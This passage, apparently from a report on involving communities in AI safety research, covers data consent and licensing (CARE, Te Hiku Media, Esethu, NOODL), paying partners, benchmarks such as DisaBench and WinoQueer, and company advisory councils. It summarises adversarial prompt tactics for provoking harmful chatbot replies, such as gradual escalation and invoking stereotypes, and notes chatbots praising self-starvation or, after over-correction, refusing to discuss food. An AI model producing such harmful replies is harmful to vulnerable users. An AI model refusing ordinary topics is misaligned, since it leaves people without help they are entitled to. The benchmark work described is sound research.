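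Reuse is a separate problem. Suppose the university team trains a small model to recognise messages from people who are starving themselves, and publishes it so that other researchers can test chatbots. An insurer could download the model and use it to screen applicants. None of the members agreed to this, and the team cannot recall the model once other people have copies.

Partners can reduce these problems by asking members for separate permissions to read a transcript, to test a chatbot with it, to train a model on it and to release that model. A member may well agree to reading and testing but refuse training and release. Testing can involve sending the transcript to the company that runs the chatbot, even though it does not change the chatbot's weights. The agreement should therefore rule out any service that stores the text or trains on it.

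A team that trains a model can keep the community's contribution separate. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) improved a speech recognition model for isiXhosa, a South African language, by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If a community later withdrew its recordings, a team using this method could delete the adapter and still have the original model. If one speaker withdrew, the team could retrain the adapter without that speaker's recordings, which would take modest computation. But this only works for copies the team controls, and Rajab and colleagues made their trained models publicly available.

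### The CARE principles

Individual consent also leaves out the interests of the group. A recording of one Māori speaker can help someone build a voice product that affects every other speaker, and the Havasupai samples revealed things about people who had never given blood. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous control of data, published four principles for such cases, known by their initials as CARE:

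- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** They have the right to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge.
- **Responsibility:** Anyone who works with the data should be able to show how the work supports Indigenous peoples, including by building their own skills.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' own view of harm and benefit should guide decisions, including decisions about future uses.

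The alliance intended CARE to complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all four principles without benefiting the people it describes.

The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance have no enforcement mechanism, and their authority comes from Indigenous peoples' right to govern themselves. A patients' charity has no such right to govern everyone with an illness, so it cannot consent on its members' behalf. It can still ask who will benefit, who decides and whose idea of harm counts.

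### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster owned collectively by five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of community control in practice. It is a data steward, meaning that it holds people's data and decides who may use it and on what terms. It began as a radio station in 1990 and for decades recorded elders and community meetings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Te Hiku's account of its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes a 2013 meeting at which elders and other native speakers passed the resolutions that led it into digital work. It put its archive online partly because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region.

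Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so in 2018 Te Hiku obtained public money to teach computers te reo Māori. The project needed more speech than the elders could provide. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days, and they read over 200,000 phrases, or more than 300 hours of speech. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the resulting system transcribes te reo Māori with 92% accuracy and speech mixing Māori and English with 82% accuracy.

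Te Hiku gathered data from 2,500 volunteers in ten days, which few university teams could expect to do. It attributes this success to the trust it had built with Māori communities, including through its years as a radio station, though enthusiasm for the language must have helped too.

Te Hiku protects the data partly by choosing where to keep it. It built its own platform because uploading recordings to a service such as Google's can give the company the right to make new works from them. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a set of slides from Te Hiku, Mahelona (2022) advises other language communities to avoid "free" services such as YouTube and Facebook, and to require more than a password when collaborators log in. Te Hiku does not reject large technology companies altogether, since the slides list Amazon's paid storage as an option and Te Hiku builds its speech models with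 NVIDIA's software.

The rest of the protection comes from rules about use. Te Hiku calls its licence a *kaitiakitanga* licence, after the Māori word for guardianship, because it regards itself as the data's caretaker, not its owner. Any benefit from the data must go back to the people it came from. Te Hiku does not release the data openly, and it judges requests for access by Māori custom. Developers who want to connect software to its language tools must sign a binding contract. The contract bans uses such as surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building new collections of Māori text or speech, according to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024).

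Te Hiku can enforce this contract against the people who sign it. It has much less power over a company that collects Māori speech elsewhere online, because New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Kukutai concludes that Māori communities may be the best defence against misuse. Some public bodies have followed Te Hiku voluntarily. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a government design lab made the licence its default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, and embeds the terms in images and videos so that people don't lose track of them.

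All of this takes money. Mahelona put Te Hiku's funding at $15 million by 2022. Much of its language work has public support, including a seven-year government grant described in Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. A support group with two employees could not run a similar operation, but it might ask a larger steward to hold its data.

### Two African licences

Communities without their own platform can attach conditions to data they publish. Rajab and colleagues released ten hours of isiXhosa speech in 2025 under the new Esethu licence. Anyone may copy and adapt the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes, as long as they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Commercial users need a separate contract and must pay a fee, which the licensors waive for African organisations. An organisation counts as African if it is registered and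 has its headquarters in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must go towards more recordings in isiXhosa or another African language.

The bodies that license the data can enforce these terms. The published extracts of the commercial agreement bind two unnamed parties and give no rights to the eight people who read the text aloud, so the speakers would probably have to rely on the licensing bodies to enforce the terms.

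The income may also be lower than expected. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from ten hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of the first ten hours and grows by 20% a quarter. On those assumptions, a year's revenue would be about 16% of that cost, enough for fewer than two more hours at the same price.

The Esethu licence drew on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino developed with colleagues in 2024. NOODL was first used in 2025, for recordings of Dholuo, a language with about five million speakers in Kenya. People who had helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. Users in developing countries pay nothing, but must share any adapted data on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit that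 the community chooses, such as money, computing power or a joint project, before they use the data.

Even specialists disagree about what commercial use the licence allows. Okorie and Omino (2025) write that users in developing countries may sell products made from the data, but only outside the developing world. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A start-up in Nairobi would need to know which reading is right before selling anything.

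Whoever provides the dataset is responsible for enforcing the licence. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically, and can regain it by correcting the breach within 30 days. But Okorie and Omino admit that providers may be unable to trace people who misuse a public dataset, let alone take them to court, and they want governments to set and enforce a standard. The licence treats every country below the World Bank's high-income line as developing, so as of April 2026 the extra obligations did not apply to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, though they would apply to a small university in Portugal.

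NOODL is spreading slowly. Tarkowski counts one dataset under the licence, but Mozilla's data platform lists others, including Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), a set of radio clips from Uganda, and *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026), recordings of a language spoken in Cameroon. The Bulu dataset's steward added conditions to the licence that allow only research use and bar people from passing the recordings on. Such additions suit the community, but they make the licence's terms vary between datasets.

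### Paying people and organisations

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues want researchers to pay community partners for preparation and travel as well as meetings, but they do not suggest a rate. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds medical studies, suggested £25 an hour or £150 a day in its 2022 guidance on paying members of the public. Accepting payment may reduce a person's welfare benefits, so researchers should explain this and let them choose a smaller payment or none.

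Payment can also pressure people to share their data. Workshop participants pointed out that someone who needs the money to feed her family may not feel free to keep her data private. It is safer to pay members the same amount for their time whether or not they hand over a transcript. They can then withdraw the transcript without losing income.

The organisation's own staff are easier to overlook, and Majumdar and colleagues found that partners usually do such work unpaid. The illustrative budget below covers one year of the charity's side of the transcript study, excluding the researchers' salaries and computing. All the figures except the £25 rate are assumptions.

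| Item | Calculation | Cost | Often left unpaid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who share and discuss transcripts | 20 people × 6 hours × £25 | £3,000 | No |
| Members' advisory panel | 6 people × 24 hours × £25 | £3,600 | Sometimes |
| Travel, childcare and interpreters | Estimate | £1,500 | No |
| Charity coordinator | 320 hours × £30 | £9,600 | Yes |
| Removing identifiers | 200 hours × £30 | £6,000 | Yes |
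| Support for distressed members | 60 hours × £30 | £1,800 | Yes |
| Director's time on the agreement and the paper | 40 hours × £45 | £1,800 | Yes |
| Independent legal advice | Estimate | £2,500 | Sometimes |
| Secure storage | Estimate | £2,000 | Sometimes |
| Share of rent and other running costs | 15% of the above | £4,770 | Yes |
| **Total** | | **£36,570** | |

The charity's staff would spend 620 hours on the project, nearly 18 weeks of full-time work, at a cost of £19,200. A grant that paid only the members and their expenses would come to £8,100. This might look generous to the university, but the charity would have to find the other £28,470 itself or do the work badly.

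Project funding gives an organisation little independence. Core funding, which isn't tied to one study and can be spent on salaries, rent or security, allows it to turn down a bad project and still pay its staff. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues note that grants to non-profits often leave out security and data protection, which a charity needs before it can safely hold anybody's transcripts. Funders may reasonably worry, though, that they cannot tell what core funding achieves.

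### When the company under study pays

There is a case for making the companies whose products do the harm pay these costs, since they profit from the products and can most easily afford it. If researchers refuse their money on principle, the charity's staff may end up working unpaid. But a company that funds a study can influence it without altering the results. Workshop participants complained that corporate funding steers research towards improving a product and away from asking whether it should exist. They had a similar worry about governments, which run automated welfare systems and fund the academics who might criticise them.

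Company funding does not always lead to results that favour the company. Meta helped to fund Okorie and Omino's work on a licence that would require companies like Meta to give something back. But a charity testing its funder's chatbot is in a different position from a lawyer drafting a licence for anyone to use.

If a company pays for the research, it can put the full amount into a fund that an independent foundation manages, and have no say over the question, the partners or the publication. The researchers can let the company check facts before they publish, and should disclose the arrangement. Recipients would still have a reason to please the company, because they might hope for a second grant. A charity might accept such money for one project, but it should not take core funding from a company whose product it is testing, because an unwelcome finding could then force the charity to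 close.

### Open science and community control

Many funders want data from the projects they support to be open to everyone, and some require a CC0 licence, under which the data's owners give up nearly all control. Funders have good reasons for this, since other scientists can find mistakes only if they can repeat the work, and openness helps newcomers who could never afford to collect the data themselves. Openness matters particularly in safety research, because a company can more easily dismiss a finding that nobody else can reproduce. Some supporters of openness told NOODL's creators that their licence would restrict access to a common resource. Okorie and Omino themselves acknowledge that yet another licence may confuse researchers.

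The workshop reached the opposite conclusion. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues advise researchers to put a community's benefit and ownership ahead of spreading the research, and to limit who can use the resulting data, software and papers, and how. Okorie and Omino illustrate the danger of unrestricted release with an invented case based on conversations with African data scientists. In it, four colleagues build a dataset covering 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A large technology company then turns it into a translation tool that local schools cannot afford.

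Stricter terms can sometimes lead to more sharing, because some creators won't release their data without them. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect spoken in Namibia, with English translations. Its creators kept the dataset to themselves because they could find no African licence that would benefit the people who had made it.

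Even advocates of open AI disagree about whether developers must release their training data. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source AI is influential, asks developers for detailed information about their training data but does not require them to release all of it. Some critics say a model isn't open without its data, since its weights derive from it. Others reply that privacy, consent and licences can make full release impossible.

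The case for releasing private transcripts in full is weak. Few members would share them on those terms, so scientists would have less evidence to check. The team can publish its code, method and overall results, and let outside researchers apply to repeat the analysis on the steward's computers. Restricted access also makes it harder for a company to train a chatbot on the test questions so that it passes without becoming safer. But if the steward admitted only friendly researchers, nobody could challenge the findings. An independent panel should decide on applications, including those from scientists who doubt the charity's account and from the company that made the chatbot.

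## Turning community knowledge into safety tests and model changes

Once a charity and a research team have agreed terms, they still have to turn what the members know into tests for a model. Suppose a member of the eating disorder charity reports that a chatbot praised her willpower when she skipped lunch. The researchers name that kind of reply and add it to a harm taxonomy, an ordered list of kinds of harm that determines what a test looks for. They write prompts that might produce the same behaviour, send them to a model, and ask people to label each reply as harmful or safe. The proportion of harmful replies is the model's score, and the company may then change the model.

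The member's knowledge can get lost at every step, often because someone else has taken over.

| Step | What members can decide | How their knowledge gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | What to report, and what hurt them | The worst affected people never hear of the study |
| Harm taxonomy | Which kinds of reply count as harm | Researchers file praise for not eating under "inaccurate medical advice" |
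| Test prompts | How a member would really put the question | Researchers write blunt requests that few members would type |
| Labels | Whether a particular reply is harmful | A rater who has never had an eating disorder reads the praise as kindness |
| Score | How to report disagreement | An average over all prompts hides one very bad category |
| Model change | What a better reply would look like | The company makes the chatbot refuse to discuss food at all |

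### Naming the harms

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a recent attempt to involve a community in most of these steps. The three authors work at Microsoft, and their test measures how language models treat disabled people. They began with hands-on red teaming and five online workshops, which over 100 disabled people attended. They collected failures first and sorted them afterwards, rather than starting from an existing taxonomy, because the usual headings, such as "quality of service", are too broad to show testers what to look for.

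Five more working sessions produced 12 categories. One is dangerous physical advice, such as telling a blind cook to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Another is erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters. A third covers replies that reinforce a mental health problem. If a user with agoraphobia asks for everything that could go wrong outdoors, a long, accurate list makes the fear worse, even though it looks like a good answer.

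Disabled contributors had an effective veto over the categories. If they did not recognise a proposed harm as meaningful, the team dropped it, however easy it was to measure. But they could not insist on including a harm that the researchers could not observe in the models' output. The finished test covers only text, for example, so it misses what happens when a bad reply reaches someone through a screen reader.

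The workshops also lasted only an hour each, so if all the participants had taken turns to speak, they would have had about three minutes each. The team reports nothing about individual contributions. This protects the participants, but people outside the team cannot tell which of their concerns the team left out.

An earlier project, *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ people online to develop a test of bias against them. The researchers asked which stereotypes had harmed respondents, defining harm broadly enough to include violence and lost jobs. They then read every answer and sorted the stereotypes by hand. A survey lets people describe painful experiences in private, but these respondents had no veto and no further part in the work.

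For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) held eight focus groups with 44 people from four American groups: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants discussed sample conversations with a chatbot, and the researchers turned their comments into 38 rules for chatbot behaviour. In one sample, the chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that they no longer qualified for a scholarship. A participant objected that such a hasty answer could discourage someone from applying to university at all.

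The STELA participants gave these reasons without knowing the researchers well. An outside firm recruited them, they went by two-letter names, and each received $150. This is further evidence that a study can get useful testimony with only narrow trust, at least when people judge sample conversations without having to reveal their own.

Bergman and colleagues compared the community's 38 rules with those developers had published for three models. About 11% of the community's rules concerned avoiding harmful content, compared with 31% to 73% of the developers' rules. About 21% asked the chatbot to be impartial, compared with at most 4% of the developers'. Participants seemed to care less about offensive language than developers expected, and more about getting a fair and well-supported answer. However, the researchers chose the samples and left out the most toxic ones to spare participants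 distress. People who saw little abuse had less reason to ask for rules against it, which may explain part of the difference.

### What an outside organisation would have added

DisaBench recruited workshop participants through a disability employee network. This was quick and reached people with every major type of disability in several parts of the world. But such a network leaves out people who cannot find work, and probably includes few who live in residential care or need constant support. Those people may depend on a chatbot more than an employee does, for instance to understand a letter about their benefits.

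An outside disability organisation could have looked for them. It could also have published its own account of any disagreement, whereas an employee may hesitate to criticise a technology company's work in front of colleagues. Kim, Tanase and Mallon acknowledge that, because they work for a company that develops AI, they may have been unintentionally inclined to describe harms in ways the company could deal with. One of the three models they tested was Microsoft's own.

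No single organisation would have settled what counts as harm. One DisaBench category treats encouraging people to hide, or "mask", a disability as harmful, but autistic self-advocates and parents' groups can disagree about this. The team took a side by including the category, perhaps without any of the parents present. Two organisations with opposing views could have labelled the same replies separately.

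### Writing the prompts

DisaBench has 175 prompts. Of these, 94 are adversarial, meaning that they try to provoke a harmful reply, and 81 are ordinary questions. Workshop participants identified four tactics that reliably brought out harm:

- asking from the point of view of an employer or policymaker
- treating a condition such as chronic fatigue as exaggerated
- starting with a harmless question and gradually asking for worse
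- invoking a common stereotype, for example about disability and work

Participants supplied the tactics used in the prompts. The team's red teamers and disability specialists wrote the prompts themselves, except for 26 that an OpenAI model drafted and a specialist revised.

The ordinary questions were worth including because about 14% of them produced harmful replies, even though nobody was trying to trick the model. For questions about mental health, the figure was 50%. A conventional red team looks for misuse, so it would probably not ask a model how a blind person can cook an egg.

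Felkner and colleagues generated 45,540 pairs of test sentences by combining 11 templates with names, pronouns, identities and 182 harmful statements from the survey. In one pair, the first sentence calls LGBTQ people sinful and the second calls heterosexual people sinful. This method covers many combinations with little effort, but the sentences do not resemble anything a user would ask. They also leave out the circumstances in which a stereotype caused harm, such as a job interview or a family argument.

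Most people who write red-teaming prompts do not involve a community. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 researchers and developers who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None reported working on red teaming with anyone from outside computer science, although a few had done so on other subjects.

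Ten of the 22 had reused existing datasets, usually keeping the original definitions of harm. One chose mostly prompts about illegal activity because these seemed the most important and straightforward. Another, who built a dataset about stigmas, asked people about them, but his team kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third struggled to decide whether a prompt about smoking cannabis was harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, although the Stanford chat logs suggest that long conversations can make a model behave worse.

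The interviewees knew this was a weakness. One thought that scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists are. But the sample provides little evidence about red teaming inside companies, since the researchers found people through public datasets and only three worked in industry. Some companies do recruit more widely. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) note in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that OpenAI invited outside specialists to join a red-teaming network in September 2023.

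Reuse can also work in a community's favour. The DisaBench team plans to add its prompts to an open-source red-teaming tool, so that people who never speak to a disabled person would still test for harms that disabled people had agreed should be included. Their tests would also have DisaBench's gaps, and some of the prompts will go out of date. Eighteen prompts contain disputed terms, and what counts as offensive varies by place. French authorities, for example, use the equivalent of "handicapped", a word many English speakers find insulting. Kim, Tanase and Mallon therefore advise against simply translating the test.

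### When raters disagree

DisaBench collected 525 responses to its prompts from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, none of which is still a leading model. Four raters with lived experience of disability labelled the responses. Two of them judged each response without knowing which model had written it. The paired raters agreed on 382 responses, calling about 67 of these harmful, and disagreed about whether the other 143 were harmful.

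A fifth rater settled the disputes, judging 57 of the responses harmful and 86 safe. This brought the total to 124 harmful responses out of 525, or 23.6%. The rate would have been very different under other rules for settling disputes.

| Treatment of the 143 disputed responses | Harmful responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count none as harmful | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
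| Let the fifth rater decide | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count all as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

The choice of adjudicator alone could therefore move the result anywhere between 12.8% and 40%. The fifth rater, who made the final decision on the hardest cases, was an expert in red teaming but the only rater with no lived experience of disability. In 86 cases, this person overruled a rater who had such experience and had seen harm, even though the project was based on the idea that lived experience is needed to recognise subtle harms.

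Kim, Tanase and Mallon say the outcome supports their approach, because the fifth rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own disability matched the category. This is weak evidence, since the fifth rater was one person and saw only the responses the others had disagreed on. A fair comparison would have several people without disabilities label all 525 responses.

The raters disagreed more than the raw figures suggest. Agreement on 382 of 525 responses is 72.8%, but most responses were safe, so two people would often agree by luck. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

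κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On average, a rater called about 26% of responses harmful. Two people who labelled that share harmful at random would agree about 61% of the time. The observed agreement was 72.8%, which gives a kappa of (0.728 − 0.611) ÷ (1 − 0.611), or roughly 0.30. The team's own figure, averaged over pairs of raters, is 0.31.

The raters' disagreement probably wasn't due to carelessness, because with the same instructions they agreed fairly well about physical danger and stereotypes. They agreed least about pity and erasure, and disputed a third of the responses on denial of rights and on advice about identity. When they rated the prompts for severity, each gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability. Giving each response a single label loses this information.

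The team recommends using several adjudicators. It could also report the range, or give more weight to the rater whose disability matches the prompt. A partner organisation could choose the adjudicator, though it would then have some power over the headline figure. If every disputed response counted as harmful, a company that trained its model to avoid such responses might end up with a model that avoids talking about disability, which is itself a form of erasure.

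An overall score can also hide which groups are worse off. After the fifth rater's decisions, the rate was 37.3% for prompts about vision, 30.0% for those about hearing and speech, and 17.5% for those about neurodiversity and learning. The hearing and speech figure is less certain because no one on the research team had direct experience of being deaf.

Software could not have replaced the raters. Two automatic filters, one from OpenAI and one that looks for hate speech, flagged only 1% and 2% of the harmful responses. Harmful advice, such as telling someone to touch a hot pan, can contain no hateful language. A company relying on such filters would receive almost no warning of these harms.

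The team intends to release the prompts and responses but not the individual labels, to protect the raters' privacy, so outsiders will not be able to examine the disagreements between raters. However, a disability organisation could inexpensively test how much the choice of raters matters by asking its own members to label the same 525 responses.

### From a score to a changed model

Neither DisaBench nor STELA changed a model. WinoQueer did, although only small ones that were easy to retrain. It used pairs of sentences that apply the same stereotype to an LGBTQ+ identity and to another identity. For each sentence in a pair, the researchers calculated the probability a model assigned to the words the two share. The score is the percentage of pairs in which this probability was higher for the sentence about LGBTQ+ people. An unbiased model would score 50. The 20 models tested averaged 66.5,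 so they assigned a higher probability to the anti-LGBTQ+ version about twice as often as to the alternative.

Felkner and colleagues then trained 16 of the models further, once on news articles about LGBTQ+ issues and once on tweets. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 after training on the news articles and to 49.5 after training on the tweets. (The paper reports falls of 10.28 and 17.98 points, both about a point too high because of a subtraction error for one model.) The researchers conclude that training on text by members of a community reduces bias more than training on text about them.

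That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The tweets came from searches for hashtags and the numbers of anti-trans bills, so some of the writers were probably allies or opponents. Tweets also differ from news in style, which could affect the score. The average of 49.5 looks almost perfect only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Half of the 16 models ended up below 50, meaning they had become more likely to attach the insults to straight or cisgender people. The training helped smaller groups, such as asexual and nonbinary people, much less than it helped LGBTQ+ people in general.

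The survey respondents had agreed to the use of short excerpts in a public test. The researchers collected more than four million tweets under Twitter's terms of service, which is a much weaker form of consent.

In a larger experiment, Anthropic, a commercial AI company, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to train a model using public input. Anthropic announced the results in October 2023. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train a model to prefer responses that fit them.

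Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators reduced these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. The researchers then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set that cut-off so that the list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution. Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction to choose one response over another.

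Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but only if the smaller one is big enough for the software to detect. A sample of 1,002 would include too few blind people to form a group. A statement they all supported would fail if most sighted voters chose "unsure". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but notes that it is still a kind of majority rule. The researchers did not analyse votes by demographic group and had no data on race, so they could not have checked how minorities fared.

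The public constitution did include a principle about being accessible and flexible towards disabled people, presumably because many people without disabilities supported it. Anthropic's own constitution had nothing so specific. The company trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard multiple-choice test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The two models were about equally good at mathematics and language. By another measure, the public model's answers to political questions resembled those of Americans slightly less than the other model's did. The researchers think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give opinions.

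These results are encouraging, but a multiple-choice test of stereotypes does not show whether a model gives a blind cook safe advice. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that it was still unclear how closely such models follow any particular principle.

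Bergman and colleagues also left open whether rules from marginalised communities reduce harm better than developers' rules do. The Anthropic experiment did not test this, since its rules came from a sample of the general public. Researchers could combine the two designs by training one model on an affected community's rules and another on the developer's, then having members of that community judge both models' responses.

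### Whom to consult about a general-purpose model

A city can work out who its housing allocation system will affect, but a company cannot do this for a general-purpose model, because the same model may tutor children in one country and draft loan decisions in another. Suresh and colleagues argue that this puts a "participatory ceiling" on how much any community can shape such a model. The ceiling exists, they argue, because a few large companies control the models and have little incentive to share decisions, and because participation works best when people discuss something they know. A teacher can say a great deal about a tutoring program in her classroom, but will find it hard to decide whether a chatbot for everybody should prioritise respect or clarity.

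Suresh and colleagues apply this argument to the methods described above, and regard both constitution voting and red teaming as consultation on the questions that matter most. People who vote on a constitution have no say in whether the company builds the model, what data it uses or who may buy it, and no guarantee that their votes will affect the model's behaviour. Red teamers can report a fault, but the developer decides whether to fix it.

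They propose moving most participation closer to the model's use by adding a middle layer, which they call the subfloor, between the general model and each finished product. In medicine, for example, patients' groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to adapt a speech recognition model, and check it for known risks. A hospital could then build on that work, and its own patients and staff could still reject the product. A union of journalists could negotiate over the use of its members' writing, which no single journalist has the power to do.

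A trial in Turkey suggests that people can judge a specific product well. *How to manage AI risks*, by the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes two workshops in Antakya, a city that earthquakes devastated in 2023. Nesta asked 24 residents about a Red Cross tool that finds damaged buildings in satellite images. The residents learned how the tool works and where it fails, for instance by underestimating damage, which could send aid to the wrong places. Afterwards, 92% were positive about its use, and their top priorities for making it safer were staff training and continued monitoring of its effects. They could compare the tool with what they had seen after the earthquakes, when many of the people assessing damage were victims themselves. However, the sample was small, and the residents heard about the tool from organisers who hoped to develop a safety label for such products. Aid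 organisations told Nesta that they would not adopt the label without strong support from donors or a successful demonstration.

Suresh and colleagues admit several problems with the three-layer proposal. Its case studies are hypothetical. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, the people responsible for each layer can blame the others. A middle layer that covered, say, the whole English language would be as remote from its users as the original company. Running a middle layer would also fall to people who may already have too little time and money.

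The objection is also weaker for testing a model than for governing it. A disability organisation does not have to represent every user to judge how a model treats disabled people, and DisaBench tested three general-purpose models this way. The objection is stronger when the company has to change the model, because users' needs differ. A long list of outdoor dangers may harm someone with agoraphobia and help someone planning a mountain walk. Very long replies strain some readers with dyslexia, while other users ask for detail. A company can train the model to respond to what a user has disclosed, or let users and customers adjust it, but any change that applies to everyone needs more than one community's agreement.

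Companies also tend to ask too late to influence such choices. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the American AI industry by Kallina and colleagues (2025), which found that companies mostly sought commercially useful opinions, usually began late in development, and rarely included people who were affected by a product but did not use it.

### Wikipedia's ORES system

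Wikipedia's volunteer editors had much more control over ORES, a machine learning service that scored edits, for example by how likely they were to be vandalism. In *ORES*, Halfaker and Geiger (2019) contrast this approach with the usual practice, in which engineers build the most accurate classifier they can and users have to accept its judgements. They wanted editors to be able to criticise and revise a classifier as they would an encyclopedia article.

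Editors could report problems, examine trial versions of a model, adjust its settings and relabel its training data. If a model had learned to treat a legitimate kind of edit as vandalism, editors could relabel the examples and the next version would learn from the corrections. Adjusting the settings let editors choose how to act on the model's scores. A low threshold for flagging edits catches more vandalism but also flags more honest mistakes by newcomers, and a community can reasonably decide for itself whether it minds missed vandalism or wrongly flagged edits more.

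Kroll and colleagues report that this process resolved many biases and errors. R. Stuart Geiger is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent assessment. The second paper also attributes the success to the whole system around the model, which was set up to act on what editors found. The Wikimedia Foundation, which ran the service, is a non-profit, and Wikipedia's editors already had years of practice arguing about rules and settling disputes in public. An eating disorder charity has none of these advantages when it deals with a chatbot company. It cannot see the training data, and the company may have commercial reasons to withhold it.

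Even in Wikipedia's case, the people who could change the system were not always those it might harm. Experienced editors could change a threshold, but a newcomer whose first edit the system wrongly flagged might leave without learning that a model was involved or that anyone could correct it.

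## Keeping the relationship going with companies and public bodies

Wikipedia's editors could report a fault in ORES and see whether the next version had fixed it. A charity that helps test a chatbot usually loses contact with the company once the study ends, and the company may replace the model within a few months. A standing arrangement lets an outside organisation give advice or report a problem without negotiating a new project each time.

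| Arrangement | Who sets the agenda | What outsiders see | Whether anyone must answer | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council (Twitter, OpenAI) | Mostly the company, though members can raise concerns | The plans the company chooses to present | No | The company can dissolve it at any time |
| Trusted reporting channel (Meta) | Partners, by choosing what to report | The outcome of their own reports, usually without reasons | No published deadline | Partners stop reporting, or the company closes it |
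| Research roundtable (Google) | Product teams bring questions, and company researchers prepare the session | How a product works and where it has already failed | No | No set date |
| Paid outside testing | Whoever writes the contract, usually the company | The model, sometimes before release and often in confidence | Only if the contract requires it | The contract or grant runs out |
| Formal review of a report | The report's writers | A draft | Only if the review has rules about it | On publication |

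Companies use words such as "council" and "partner" loosely, so an organisation that receives an invitation should ask about each of these points.

### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016. Around 100 civil rights, child protection and other groups volunteered advice on problems such as hate speech, suicide and child exploitation, according to *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022). The groups did not rule on particular posts and could not decide policy. Patricia Cartes, who set up the council while working at Twitter, said its members could tell the company how a new policy or product might affect their communities.

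The council ended less than seven weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. The new management kept rescheduling the council's meetings. On 8 December three members resigned, saying publicly that users' safety was declining. Musk amplified claims that they had done too little about child sexual exploitation, and they became targets of online abuse. Other members asked Twitter to stop misrepresenting what the council did. On 12 December, less than an hour before a scheduled meeting, the company dissolved the council by email. Sixteen former members responded with the *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), in which they accuse Twitter's leaders of putting them in danger.

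According to the Committee to Protect Journalists, a former member of the council, the email offered "bilateral or small group meetings" instead (CPJ, 2022). Such meetings could still produce good advice, but an organisation that meets a company alone cannot easily find out whether others have given the same warning.

When Twitter closed the council, members lost a regular way to raise concerns, and some were no longer safe. Cartes said the closure left Twitter without checks and balances, but this overstates the council's power, since the company had never had to follow its advice.

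### Google's research roundtable

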